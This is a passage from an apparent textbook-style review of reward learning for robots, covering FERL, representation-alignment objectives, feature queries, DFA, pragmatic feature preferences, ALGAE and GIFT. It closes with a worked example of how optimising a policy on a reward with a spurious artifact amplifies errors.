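Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, illustrate this with a person who guides a robot's arm around a laptop so that coffee won't spill on it. The person happens to hold the cup upright throughout, and the path curves because it goes around something. Compared with the average path the arm could have taken, this one has more distance from the laptop, less tilt and more curvature, so under the maximum-entropy rule all three explanations gain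 support. They lead to different behaviour later:

| What the learned reward favours | Laptop off to the side | Laptop on the straight route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Straight path | Path around the laptop |
| An upright cup | Straight path, cup upright | Straight over the laptop, cup upright |
| Curved paths | Pointless detour | Detour that may or may not avoid the laptop |

Ten more demonstrations with the same layout would fit all three explanations equally well. A straight path with the laptop off to the side would count against a liking for curves, and an empty cup carried on its side around the laptop would count against uprightness. But each contrast removes only one rival explanation, and a network that takes the raw state as input can fit the demonstrations in ways nobody has thought of. The person would have to give many demonstrations, varied in the right ways.

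### Feature Expansive Reward Learning, step by step

In Bobu and colleagues' alternative, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), people teach features first and then the reward. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters relative to everything else, whereas in FERL the person teaches a feature on its own, using an input called a feature trace.

To give a trace, the person moves the arm from where the feature is strongly present to where it is absent, so that the feature's value decreases throughout the motion. For closeness to a laptop, the trace starts with the hand directly above the laptop and ends where the person is comfortable with the distance. A few traces in different directions and from different heights cover the surrounding space. The person doesn't have to put a number on how close the hand is, which people do unreliably.

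A neural network $\phi$ then learns the feature from pairs of situations. For any two situations $s$ and $s'$ on the same trace, with $s$ earlier, the feature should be higher at $s$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{order}} = -\sum_{(s,\, s')} \log \sigma\big(\phi(s) - \phi(s')\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a feature in place of the reward and moments in a movement in place of answers. A trace of 31 situations, the average length in the experiments, contains 465 such pairs, so ten traces yield 4,650. These pairs aren't independent, since they come from only ten movements, but a person can supply them quickly.

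The order within each trace doesn't show how one trace compares with another. The network could let one trace fall from 5 to 4 and another from 2 to 1, though both began right above the laptop. So a second loss pulls all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another:

$$L_{\text{equal}} = -\sum_{(s,\, s')} \Big[\log \sigma\big(\phi(s) - \phi(s')\big) + \log \sigma\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\Big]$$

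This sum runs over pairs of starts and pairs of ends, and each term is smallest when the two values are equal. Training minimises $L_{\text{order}} + \lambda L_{\text{equal}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. If a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

Once the network has learned the feature, the robot rescales it and adds it to its list. If the robot had asked for traces because a push gave a $\hat\beta$ below a threshold, it gives the new feature a weight of zero, updates its weights using the original push, which it can now interpret, and plans a new path. If the person is building a reward from scratch, they teach all the features one by one and then give a few demonstrations, from which the robot finds the weights using the maximum-entropy rule.

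Traces also cover situations that demonstrations leave out. Every trace for the laptop feature starts with the hand holding coffee over the laptop, the worst place for it. Good demonstrations contain no examples of this position, because a person trying to protect the laptop avoids it.

### How well taught features work

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning on a real seven-jointed arm. The robot's raw state consisted of 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. In the first tests, the robot already had two features and lacked a third, which was the distance to the laptop, the table or a person. Deep inverse reinforcement learning also received the two known features, along with demonstrations chosen to be as informative as possible. Its ten demonstrations averaged 61 situations each, which gave it roughly twice as many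 data points as FERL had from ten traces.

The error was the difference between the learned and the true reward over 10,000 situations, many of them far from anything in training. FERL's error was lower for every amount of data, and it fell as traces were added. The rival method's error did not fall steadily between one demonstration and ten. The second set of tests started without any features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. FERL used up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while the rival method used up to 30 demonstrations.

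| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | FERL compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward (p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulator | Closer to the true reward (p < 0.0001) |
| The whole reward | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward (p < 0.0001) |
| The whole reward | Novices, simulator | No significant difference |

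A smaller error in the reward didn't always lead to better behaviour. When an expert taught the whole reward, the paths planned with FERL were not significantly better than the rival method's across the three tasks. They were better when Bobu and colleagues left out the task in which the reward depended only on distance to the table, where the rival method also did well.

The novices were 12 people with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they taught the features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, which several complained about. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. With one missing feature, the novices' features were good enough to beat the rival method. When the robot had to combine several of them into a whole reward,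 the advantage disappeared. Bobu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the rival method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. No novice taught a complete reward, since an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features.

The comparison shows how much it helps when a person can say which aspect of a task matters, but not that people can always do so. The experimenters told the novices which features to teach, whereas an owner at home would first have to notice that the robot lacked one. Some features, such as comfort, may also be too abstract to trace with a robot's arm.

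Artifacts can also get into the features. When Bobu and colleagues trained feature networks on both positions and orientations, spurious correlations in the raw state made learning difficult, so they gave each network only one of the two. The network that learned distance to the laptop, for example, never received the hand's orientation. This worked because they already knew that orientation was irrelevant to that feature, but learning from the raw state was supposed to make such prior knowledge unnecessary.

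### Representation alignment as an objective

FERL adds features one at a time. Bobu and Peng argue more generally that robots should ask people about the representation before learning any task. They suggest looking for exercises that teach the whole representation at once. In similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL), for example, people see three behaviours at a time and pick the two most alike.

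A later paper sets out what such methods should aim for. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and concluded that many failures come from a mismatch between the robot's representation and the person's. They give four desiderata for a good representation:

- It captures everything relevant to the task, so that the intended reward can be expressed in it.
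- It leaves out what is irrelevant, so that the reward cannot rest on spurious correlations.
- People can teach it with little time and effort.
- People can understand it, so that they can see what the system's behaviour depends on.

The paper turns these into an optimisation problem. Let $s$ be a sequence of situations, $o_H$ what the person observes of it and $o_R$ what the robot's sensors record. The person's representation turns $o_H$ into a list of features $\phi_H(o_H)$, and the robot's turns $o_R$ into $\phi_R(o_R)$. The best robot representation is the one with the highest alignment score $\psi$:

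$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \big\| F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\|^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term measures how well a linear map $F$ can recover the person's features from the robot's, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every dimension of the robot's representation. There is no separate term for explainability. The map has to be linear because a complicated one would take many labels to learn, and the method aims to save people effort. Linearity also helps with reward learning. If the intended reward is $w \cdot \phi_H$ and $\phi_H = F^\top \phi_R$, then the reward equals $(Fw) \cdot \phi_R$, which is a weighted sum of the robot's own features, so the robot can learn it by adjusting its ordinary weights.

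The case of the body and the laptop shows how the score works. Let the person care only about whether the cup is clear of their body (1 if it is, 0 if not), and suppose the robot could use that feature, clearance from the laptop, or both. During training the laptop sits next to the person, so both features are 0 or both are 1. If someone moves the laptop, one can be 1 while the other is 0. With one sequence for each combination and $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are:

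| Robot's features | Score on the two training combinations | Score on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from the body | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Clearance from the laptop | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Both | −0.2 | −0.2 |

On the training combinations, the artifact scores as well as the real feature and better than the two together. The penalty on dimensions removes redundant features, but it doesn't favor the real feature over an equivalent artifact. Their scores differ only on combinations that never occurred in training, where the best linear map from the laptop feature still leaves an error of 1.5.

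A robot therefore cannot compute the score from its training data alone. The score sums over all possible sequences, and a sum over only the training data would omit the cases in which an artifact would show up. The score also depends on $\phi_H$, which, like the intended reward, nobody observes directly. A robot can ask people to label their features, but a general-purpose map would need many labels, and people label imprecisely.

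So the objective is better understood as a standard for judging representations than as a training loss. It explains why FERL can help, since traces give direct evidence about one of the person's features and include situations that good demonstrations avoid. But the traces cover only a small part of the sum.

### Asking about features that vary

A robot can have the right features and still get little information about some of them. People who concentrate on keeping a cup level may pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop, even if they care about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a way to find such features. The method starts from the observation that a feature varies little across demonstrations when people consistently aim for a certain value. If it varies widely, people may have neglected it.

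How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the method needs a standard of comparison. Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who pursue every possible combination of features and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator pursues it and when they don't. The robot then computes each feature's variance in the real demonstrations and finds the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern. It names those features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.

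The trouble with this inference is that a feature may vary because the person doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues' own model of the demonstrator shows that the variance can't settle the matter:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Each feature now has its own reliability $\beta_i$, which represents how much attention the person paid to it. Since $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ appear only as a product, a person who doesn't care about the laptop ($\theta_i = 0$) and one who cares but wasn't paying attention ($\beta_i = 0$) produce the same distribution of demonstrations, so no analysis of the demonstrations can distinguish them.

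Suppose that before any demonstration there is a 60% chance that the person cares about a feature and attends to it, a 10% chance that they care but neglect it, and a 30% chance that they are indifferent. Suppose also that the feature is ten times as likely to vary widely if the person neglects it or is indifferent to it as if they attend to it. After wide variation, the chances become 13%, 22% and 65%. The variation is good evidence that the person wasn't controlling the feature, but indifference is still three times as likely as neglect, as it was at the start.

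Merker and colleagues' method deals with this ambiguity in two ways. Before looking at the variances, it has a language model discard features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. In the example, this would lower the 30%. The filter can't help with a person whose preferences are unusual, because it relies on what people typically want. The robot's request for more demonstrations is supposed to settle the remaining cases.

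This worked well in simulation. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, followed by up to five that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The robot generally recovered the true reward faster than one that asked about random features. The gain was small when the neglected feature was distance to the table, because paths that did well on the other three features could happen to stay low. The simulated person was indifferent only to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the filter was meant to remove. Merker and colleagues did not simulate a person who was indifferent to something most people care about.

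The study with real people did not test this either. The 12 participants learned all four goals before teaching a real arm, so the design ruled out indifference. The explanation also always named the right feature, so the study did not test the variance method. It tested whether naming a feature produces better demonstrations than asking without guidance or first showing the robot's current behaviour.

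Normalised reward rose by 0.021 with an explanation, and fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a display of the robot's behaviour. But much of this gain came from how the method fits the reward. After an explanation, it weights the demonstrations on the assumption that people attended to the named feature in the new ones and to the other features in the old ones. Without those weights, reward fell by 0.017 even with an explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weights in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. In practice, the weights are justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to, so the explanation is still useful. The study gives less support to the idea that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more informative.

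Naming a feature also didn't tell people what to do about it. Participants varied more on the named feature in the explanation condition than in the other conditions. In the task about distance to a person, the standard deviation of their averages was 0.099, compared with 0.022 without guidance. Some took the request to mean keeping a safe working distance, and others moved as far away as they could. The variance test is meant for one person's demonstrations, so this doesn't refute it. But a robot that pooled demonstrations from several members of a household could mistake such a disagreement for neglect of the feature.

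Low variance can also be misleading. If the laptop always stands at the far edge of the table, the cup's distance to it may hardly change, whatever the person wants. Merker and colleagues list constant features as one cause of under-specification, but a test for wide variation is poorly suited to finding them. Like any method that works from a fixed list of features, theirs also can't generate questions about a feature that isn't on the list.

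The wording of the request also matters when a person is indifferent to a feature. The robot asked people to show it how to move while focusing on the named feature, so they couldn't answer that the feature didn't matter. Someone who has no view about the laptop might keep the cup away from it just because the robot mentioned it. The fitting would then treat that distance as deliberate. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask whether the uncertain features matter before requesting demonstrations.

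## Peng et al.: asking people which features matter

The participants in Merker and colleagues' study had no way to tell the robot that a feature was irrelevant. Andi Peng, a researcher at MIT, has worked with several groups of co-authors, often including Bobu, on methods that ask people which features matter. The methods start from the claim that a demonstration or a comparison shows what a person prefers but not why. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who picks one wild mushroom over another. The choice doesn't show whether the person went by colour, shape or weight. A chef may choose by taste and a collector by how exotic the mushroom looks.

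Because reasons differ between people, a designer can't specify them beforehand, and only the person knows which features are irrelevant to them. Their answer about which features matter is direct evidence about their representation, the unknown part of Bobu, Peng and colleagues' alignment objective. It could also replace many examples, because learning that weight is irrelevant rules out every reward that depends on weight. But this works only if people know their reasons and report them completely.

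### A robot that fails on a glass mug

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where every mug was ceramic or metal. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner can't tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused the crash. Even a designer who knew it was the glass wouldn't know how to fix the robot, because one owner might want it to treat glass mugs like ceramic ones, while another might consider the glass object a cup and not want it fetched.

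Their method, DFA, goes through these steps:

1. The owner demonstrates the task once with the glass mug.
2. A computer edits the scene by changing visual concepts, such as the mug's material or an object's colour, and works out what the robot would do in each edited scene.
3. It selects the edited scene with the fewest changes in which the robot acts as the owner did.
4. The owner watches the failed attempt and the successful run in the edited scene, here with a ceramic mug, and says whether the changed concept matters for the task.
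5. If it doesn't matter, the computer copies the demonstration once for every value of that concept, keeping the actions the same, and trains the robot on the copies.

The edited scene is called a counterfactual. If $s$ is the real scene, $a_t^H$ the owner's action at step $t$ and $a_t(s')$ the robot's action in an edited scene $s'$, the search solves

$$\min_{s'} \; \#\{\text{concepts that differ between } s \text{ and } s'\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t(s') - a_t^H| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t$$

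The copying in the last step is a form of data augmentation. In one of the simulators, objects come in 81 colours, so one demonstration becomes 81 when the owner says that an object's colour is irrelevant.

The same search could reveal that a car relies on its brake indicator. Suppose the car brakes only when this dashboard light is on, and its owner demonstrates braking for a pedestrian while the light is off. The smallest edit that makes the car brake too is switching on the light. The owner says that the light doesn't matter, and training on copies of each recording with the light on and off removes the correlation between the light and braking.

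This works only if the light is among the concepts that the computer can edit. Peng and colleagues assume access to a list of concepts and an image editor. Their experiments used simulators and tried every possible edit, which would be impractical in a cluttered home. The answers are also coarse. An owner can say that colour is irrelevant, but can't say that blue and green are fine and red isn't.

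DFA adapts a policy without fitting a reward model. The robot imitates demonstrations that incorporate the owner's answer. The same answer could constrain a reward model to give equal scores to two scenes that differ only in the mug's material.

### How well people answer

In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to list the concepts that mattered for a robot's task, without showing them counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure how the concepts would affect the robot. The other three left out concepts that mattered. For the task "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they listed the target's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would always be a pan.

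In the main study, 20 participants gave 240 answers about failures in three simulated environments. In the simplest, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In another, it fetched a key to open a door, and in the third, a robot arm placed one object on another. People identified the cause of a failure significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual (p < 0.001 in every environment). The gain was largest for the robot arm, where objects had 29 possible shapes as well as the 81 colours. This shows that people can read a counterfactual, but the task was not hard, since the edited scene differed from the real one only in the concept they had to name.

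The computer can't work out whether the concept matters, but people can tell it. The concept mattered in some tasks, such as when the robot had to go to the blue object and the edited scene showed a red one. Participants correctly rejected the counterfactual in 79% of these cases. Their answers differed significantly from those they gave when the concept was irrelevant (p < 0.001), so they weren't just approving whatever they saw.

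In the other 21% of cases, a participant's answer would have trained the robot to ignore something important. The experimenters also wrote the goals, so participants could find the word "blue" in the instructions. An owner at home would have to work out the answer from their own preferences.

Peng and colleagues then trained robots on augmented demonstrations and chose the right concept as often as participants had. With more accurate feedback, the robots needed less data to perform well, and feedback based on counterfactuals did better than feedback based on the failure alone. But the researchers ran this test only on tasks where the changed concept was irrelevant, so it measures the benefit of correctly dismissing a concept and not the harm of dismissing one that matters.

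### Adding reasons to comparisons

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* applies the idea to reward models. The reward for an option $a$ is a weighted sum of scores for its features,

$$r(a) = \sum_j \theta_j\, r_j(a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the value of feature $j$, such as green for colour, $r_j$ scores that value, and $\theta_j$ is the weight of the feature. People compare two mushrooms as a whole and also feature by feature: do they prefer the colour of A or of B, and the size of A or of B? The loss combines both kinds of answer:

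$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{options}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{features}}, \qquad L_{\text{features}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_j \log \sigma\big(r_j(\text{preferred value}) - r_j(\text{other value})\big)$$

$L_{\text{options}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for whole mushrooms, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. A value of 0.5 worked best.

The feature questions teach the model which values are better, for example that green beats brown. They don't directly teach it how much colour counts, because $\theta_j$ doesn't appear in $L_{\text{features}}$. They also can't record indifference, since every answer has to favour one of the two values.

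Peng and colleagues therefore ask people which features mattered to their choice, and treat every feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. They call this a pragmatic inference, after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers convey without saying it. The computer then creates new training pairs by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two options while keeping the person's choice.

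Suppose a person prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and says the first feature, perhaps poison content, was the one that mattered. The computer swaps the second feature's values between the two mushrooms and adds the new pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), with (0, 2) preferred. The feature differences are (−10, −1) in the original pair and (−10, 1) in the new one. The same kind of reversed pair settled the example of accuracy and length, but this one was made without finding a second pair of mushrooms.

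In that example, the training pairs differed by (1, 1), and three very different sets of weights fitted them equally well. If the rater says that accuracy was the reason, the swap adds a pair that differs by (1, −1):

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Loss on the original pair | Loss on the swapped pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 |

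The swap penalises any contribution an unmentioned feature makes to the lead. Let $u$ be the part of the lead from the mentioned features and $v$ the part from an unmentioned one. The original and swapped pairs together have a loss of $-\log \sigma(u+v) - \log \sigma(u-v)$, which is smallest at $v = 0$ for any $u$. With several unmentioned features, the computer swaps them in every combination. If a mushroom has six features and the person mentions one, a single answer gives up to 31 new pairs.

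Peng and colleagues considered filling in any possible value for an unmentioned feature, which would treat the feature as irrelevant in general. They chose the more cautious approach of swapping only the values in the pair, which treats the feature as irrelevant to that one choice. The difference matters because a person may not mention weight when two mushrooms weigh almost the same, but still care about it when one is much heavier. For small model weights $\theta_j$, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the swapped values, so swapping nearly equal values has little effect on the model.

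### Mushrooms, flights and 36 participants

In the first experiments, a simulated user answered every question correctly. The mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, and the true reward depended on one, three or all six features. Reward models trained with both feature comparisons and swaps needed fewer examples than models trained on whole-mushroom comparisons alone, and each addition also helped on its own. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, as one would expect, because only features that don't affect the reward can be swapped, and there are five of those when one feature matters and none when all six do.

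A second task used descriptions from an earlier study in which people had explained their flight preferences in their own words. Each flight had eight features, including price, number of stops and airline. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than a method using plain comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy.

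Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online, in three groups of 12, and asked each person 30 questions about mushrooms. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared their features, and the third did both and described what mattered. The rewards learned from the third group's answers were the most accurate, and the gain was again largest when few features mattered.

Participants who compared features without describing their reasons found the task harder than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.02), and they took longer (p = 0.03). Those who also described their reasons showed neither difference. This is odd because, according to the paper, they did the same feature comparisons and wrote descriptions as well. With 12 people per group, the groups may have differed by chance. A study of this size can't show that giving reasons takes no extra effort, but it suggests the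 effort is bearable.

### Reasons that go without saying

The swap can do harm when a rater leaves out a reason. Suppose a rater compares a clear, accurate chatbot answer with a muddled, wrong one. The rater picks the first and writes only "clearer explanation", because accuracy seems too obvious to mention. The computer then swaps the accuracy of the two answers and adds a pair in which the rater supposedly prefers a clear, wrong answer to a muddled, accurate one.

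Suppose the original pair differs by one unit in clarity and one in accuracy. Without the reason, a fit that starts from zero gives both features the same weight, so a clear wrong answer and a muddled accurate one get the same score. Adding the swap moves the weight to clarity, so the rater's explanation makes the reward model worse. If the clear wrong answer now scores 2 higher, the model gives the accurate answer only a 12% chance of being preferred.

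Other comparisons in which raters do mention accuracy can correct this. The damage is greatest when a feature affects people's choices and often differs between the options, but people rarely mention it. Naming too many features does much less harm because it only reduces the number of swaps.

The three pilot participants who forgot to list the pan's shape show that such omissions happen. Their task was harder than a rater's in one respect, because they had to imagine scenes they hadn't seen, while a rater comparing two mushrooms can see both. But the study of 36 people doesn't show that raters do better, because its participants received a written reward function for each set of questions and learned to calculate scores from it. The function gave them every reason, so they had none to take for granted.

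Demonstrations raise the same issue. Merker and colleagues point out that current methods treat inconsistent behaviour towards a feature as evidence that it matters little, rather than as possible neglect. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, which starts from the observation that people's instructions to robots leave out things that matter to them. The two Peng papers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone asked to explain a choice will probably say more than someone giving an order. Still, it would be easy to check the inference by showing the rater one of the swapped pairs and asking whether their choice stays the same.

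A practical obstacle is that features of text are harder to swap than those of mushrooms. Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example, because nobody can exchange the toxicity of two answers and leave everything else unchanged. ReCouPLe, a later training method, also learns from stated reasons.

### When a language model chooses the features

People get tired of answering questions, and much of what a robot needs to know is common sense. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) therefore put some of the questions to a language model. A person describes a task in words, such as "bring me a fruit". GPT-4 selects the relevant objects and colours in the scene, and the computer blanks out the rest before the robot learns from demonstrations. The robot can't pick up a spurious correlation with an object it never receives as input. Policies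 trained this way performed about as well as those trained on features people had selected by hand, and the method took people far less time. Like DFA, it trains a policy by imitation and doesn't learn a reward.

This approach fails when the instruction leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose someone tells a robot to throw away a can. In one demonstration they walk it straight over a shirt on the floor, and in another they steer it around a drill. The instruction mentions neither object, so the language model discards both, and nothing in the remaining input explains the detour around the drill.

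*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* uses the unexplained detour to infer what the person prefers. The computer looks for two demonstrations that differ even though their scenes look the same after filtering. It gives descriptions of both scenes to GPT-4, which lists preferences that could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and assigns each a probability. If one preference is clearly the most probable, the robot adopts it; otherwise, it asks the person.

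Peng and colleagues tested this on nine simulated tasks with preferences that most people share, such as sweeping food around a stove only when the stove is hot. The method tended to do better than the methods it was compared with, but the advantage was significant in only four tasks. In a study with 12 people whose preferences were personal, such as a favourite food, asking them led to better policies than relying on the language model's guess. The participants also found it much less frustrating to state a preference in a sentence than to edit a list of features (p < 0.001).

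A real robot that had seen the demonstrations with the shirt and the drill then avoided a laptop and walked over a pair of trousers. This is the right behaviour, but it doesn't confirm that the robot behaved this way for the right reason. Avoiding electronics, avoiding hard objects and avoiding expensive objects would all produce the same path. A brick or an old radio on the floor would distinguish between them. The demonstrations fit all three explanations, so the choice of explanation depends on what the language model has learned about what people usually want.

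### ALGAE: adding features one at a time

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, bring language models into reward learning. They call a feature set under-specified if it lacks a feature that is relevant to the task, and a reward under-specified if it is built on such a set. Their method, ALGAE, repairs the set in a loop:

1. The robot fits weights to its current features from the demonstrations, using the maximum-entropy rule.
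2. It plans the best path under the resulting reward.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, receives this path, the person's demonstration, a description of the task and a list of the known features. It proposes one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
4. The language model writes code that computes the feature from the robot's raw data.
5. The robot adds the feature, fits the weights again and plans a new path. If this path is close enough to the demonstration, the loop ends. Otherwise it starts again.

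Suppose a robot's only feature is distance to its goal, so it plans to carry a cup of coffee straight over a laptop, but a person guides the cup around it. The person might just prefer curved paths, but a language model will probably suggest distance from the laptop as the missing feature, because it has learned from human text that spilled coffee can damage a laptop. ALGAE needs only the demonstrations to get this far, whereas Feature Expansive Reward Learning needed a person to notice the missing feature and teach it with traces.

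Peng and colleagues tested the learned rewards after moving the goal or the relevant object. The scores below are for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup after the relevant object had moved. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

| What the person cared about | ALGAE | Reward written by a language model | Reward learned from the full state | Random path |
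|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| An upright cup | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from a person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The reward learned from the full state took as input all 97 numbers that described each moment. In the laptop task, it did no better than a random path once the laptop had moved. It had fitted the demonstrations without learning anything about the laptop that carried over to the new position.

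In another comparison, a language model proposed all the features at once, without seeing how the robot's path differed from the demonstration, and the robot then learned their weights. This scored 0.54 in the laptop task, compared with 0.93 for ALGAE. Peng and colleagues found that language models used this way tend to add many irrelevant features, each of which can pick up a spurious correlation. ALGAE's advantage therefore seems to come both from the language model's common sense and from adding one feature at a time in response to a specific failure.

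ALGAE's advantage disappeared when the person cared about distance from people. It tied with the reward that the language model wrote without any demonstrations, and scored 0.66 against 0.67 when the goal moved instead of the object. The lead in the table task is also uncertain, because the standard errors (0.12 and 0.15) are larger than the gap. Each score comes from five test scenes and three training runs. The laptop result is well outside the margin of error, and so are most of the results in three simple grid worlds, where ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00.

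The gap between ALGAE and the rewards written by a language model was wider in tests on a real robot. The rooms contained irrelevant objects, and the language model included the robot's position relative to all of them.

ALGAE's rule for ending the loop used information that a real robot wouldn't have. The loop ended when the planned path was close enough to the demonstration, and Peng and colleagues compared the two on the true features, which the method is supposed to discover. They acknowledge this and suggest that a person could judge the path instead. On the true features, two paths count as the same if they differ only in ways the person doesn't care about. A robot that compared raw positions would detect those differences and might keep adding features to explain them.

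Even with the true features, the test can miss mistakes because it compares paths only in the scene where the person gave the demonstration. If the language model proposes an artifact that happens to produce the demonstrated path there, the loop ends and the artifact stays in the reward. A person who watched the robot in the same scene would approve the reward too. Moving the laptop before asking for approval would be a better test.

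### GIFT: using an old reward on new objects

ALGAE finds features for the scene in which the person taught the robot. GIFT, by Amin and colleagues, deals with objects the robot encounters later. The paper traces reward misspecification to demonstrations that cover only some of the possible situations. For example, a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop because they want to keep liquids away from anything water can damage, but the robot learns to avoid laptops.

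Amin and colleagues distinguish this from a second problem, which arises even when the reward is right for everything in the training data. A reward learned from packing a paintbrush may score modelling clay arbitrarily because clay never appeared in training.

GIFT addresses both problems without changing the learned reward. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary paths, such as the shortest ones, and describes the intent behind the difference, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets new objects, the language model uses this intent to match each of them to an object from training or to label it a distractor. If $f$ is this matching, $\hat\omega$ the inferred intent, $\xi$ a new path and $R$ the old reward, the robot uses

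$$\tilde R(\xi) = R\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi)\big)$$

When the intent is "pack art supplies", clay replaces the paintbrush, so packing clay gets the same reward that packing a paintbrush did. A toothbrush becomes a distractor, although it resembles a paintbrush more than clay does in name and shape.

The tests covered four tasks with more than 50 new objects: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The researchers measured how often each method correctly identified which of two paths the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% in packing and storing and by 7% in the other two tasks. The other methods matched objects by how they looked, by their descriptions, or by a language model's judgement without an inferred intent.

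The last of these is the most informative comparison because it used the same language model. Without an intent, the model missed many of the relevant objects, so general knowledge of objects was not enough. The methods based on appearance and descriptions also made predictable errors, such as treating a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring when the intent was to store valuables. GIFT was also run on a real robot arm with intents inferred from real demonstrations, where it favoured packing the clay and storing a phone over doing the same with irrelevant objects.

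These results are about which objects matter, and they don't show that GIFT removes other artifacts. Its design suggests that it can't, because the matching replaces one object with another but leaves the robot's position and movement unchanged. If the old reward favours curved paths because the demonstrations happened to curve, it will also favour them around new objects.

Amin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that matching introduces. Let $K$ be the similarity, between 0 and 1, of a new situation $s'_t$ and its match. If the reward changes by at most $L$ times the dissimilarity $1 - K$, then

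$$\big|\tilde R(\xi) - R(\xi)\big| \le L \sum_t \Big(1 - K\big(f_{\hat\omega}(s'_t),\, s'_t\big)\Big)$$

The bound compares GIFT's score for the new objects with the old reward's score, not with the intended reward. But GIFT is supposed to replace the old reward's scores for unfamiliar objects. Counting clay and the paintbrush as fully similar, with $K = 1$, would require the old reward to score them equally already, and then the robot wouldn't need GIFT for them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

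The inferred intent can also be too broad or too narrow. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" equally well, but only the first includes clay. Amin and colleagues report that language models may vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer, and GIFT currently cannot detect its own uncertainty. They propose that a future version ask the person when it is uncertain.

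## What happens when a policy is trained on a reward that contains an artifact

Training a policy on a reward model makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that never appeared in the feedback. An artifact can therefore cause no visible mistakes when the reward model ranks familiar answers, but do harm once a policy trains on it.

### How an accurate reward can favour the worse answer

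Suppose a reward model has learned

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \text{quality} + 0.6 \cdot \text{artifact}$$

where quality and artifact are each 0 or 1. In the training data they coincide, so good answers have both and bad answers have neither. Good answers score 1 and bad ones 0. The model ranks every pair correctly.

Now suppose the policy can give two new answers, one with quality only and one with the artifact only. They score 0.4 and 0.6. As in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, here $e^{r/T}$, where a low temperature $T$ means strong optimisation. If the two answers are equally likely at first, the bad one ends up with probability

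$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{e^{0.6/T}}{e^{0.4/T} + e^{0.6/T}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.2}{T}\right)$$

This is 55% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.1 and more than 99.9% at 0.02. The error in the reward is the same each time, but stronger optimisation makes the resulting error in behaviour larger.

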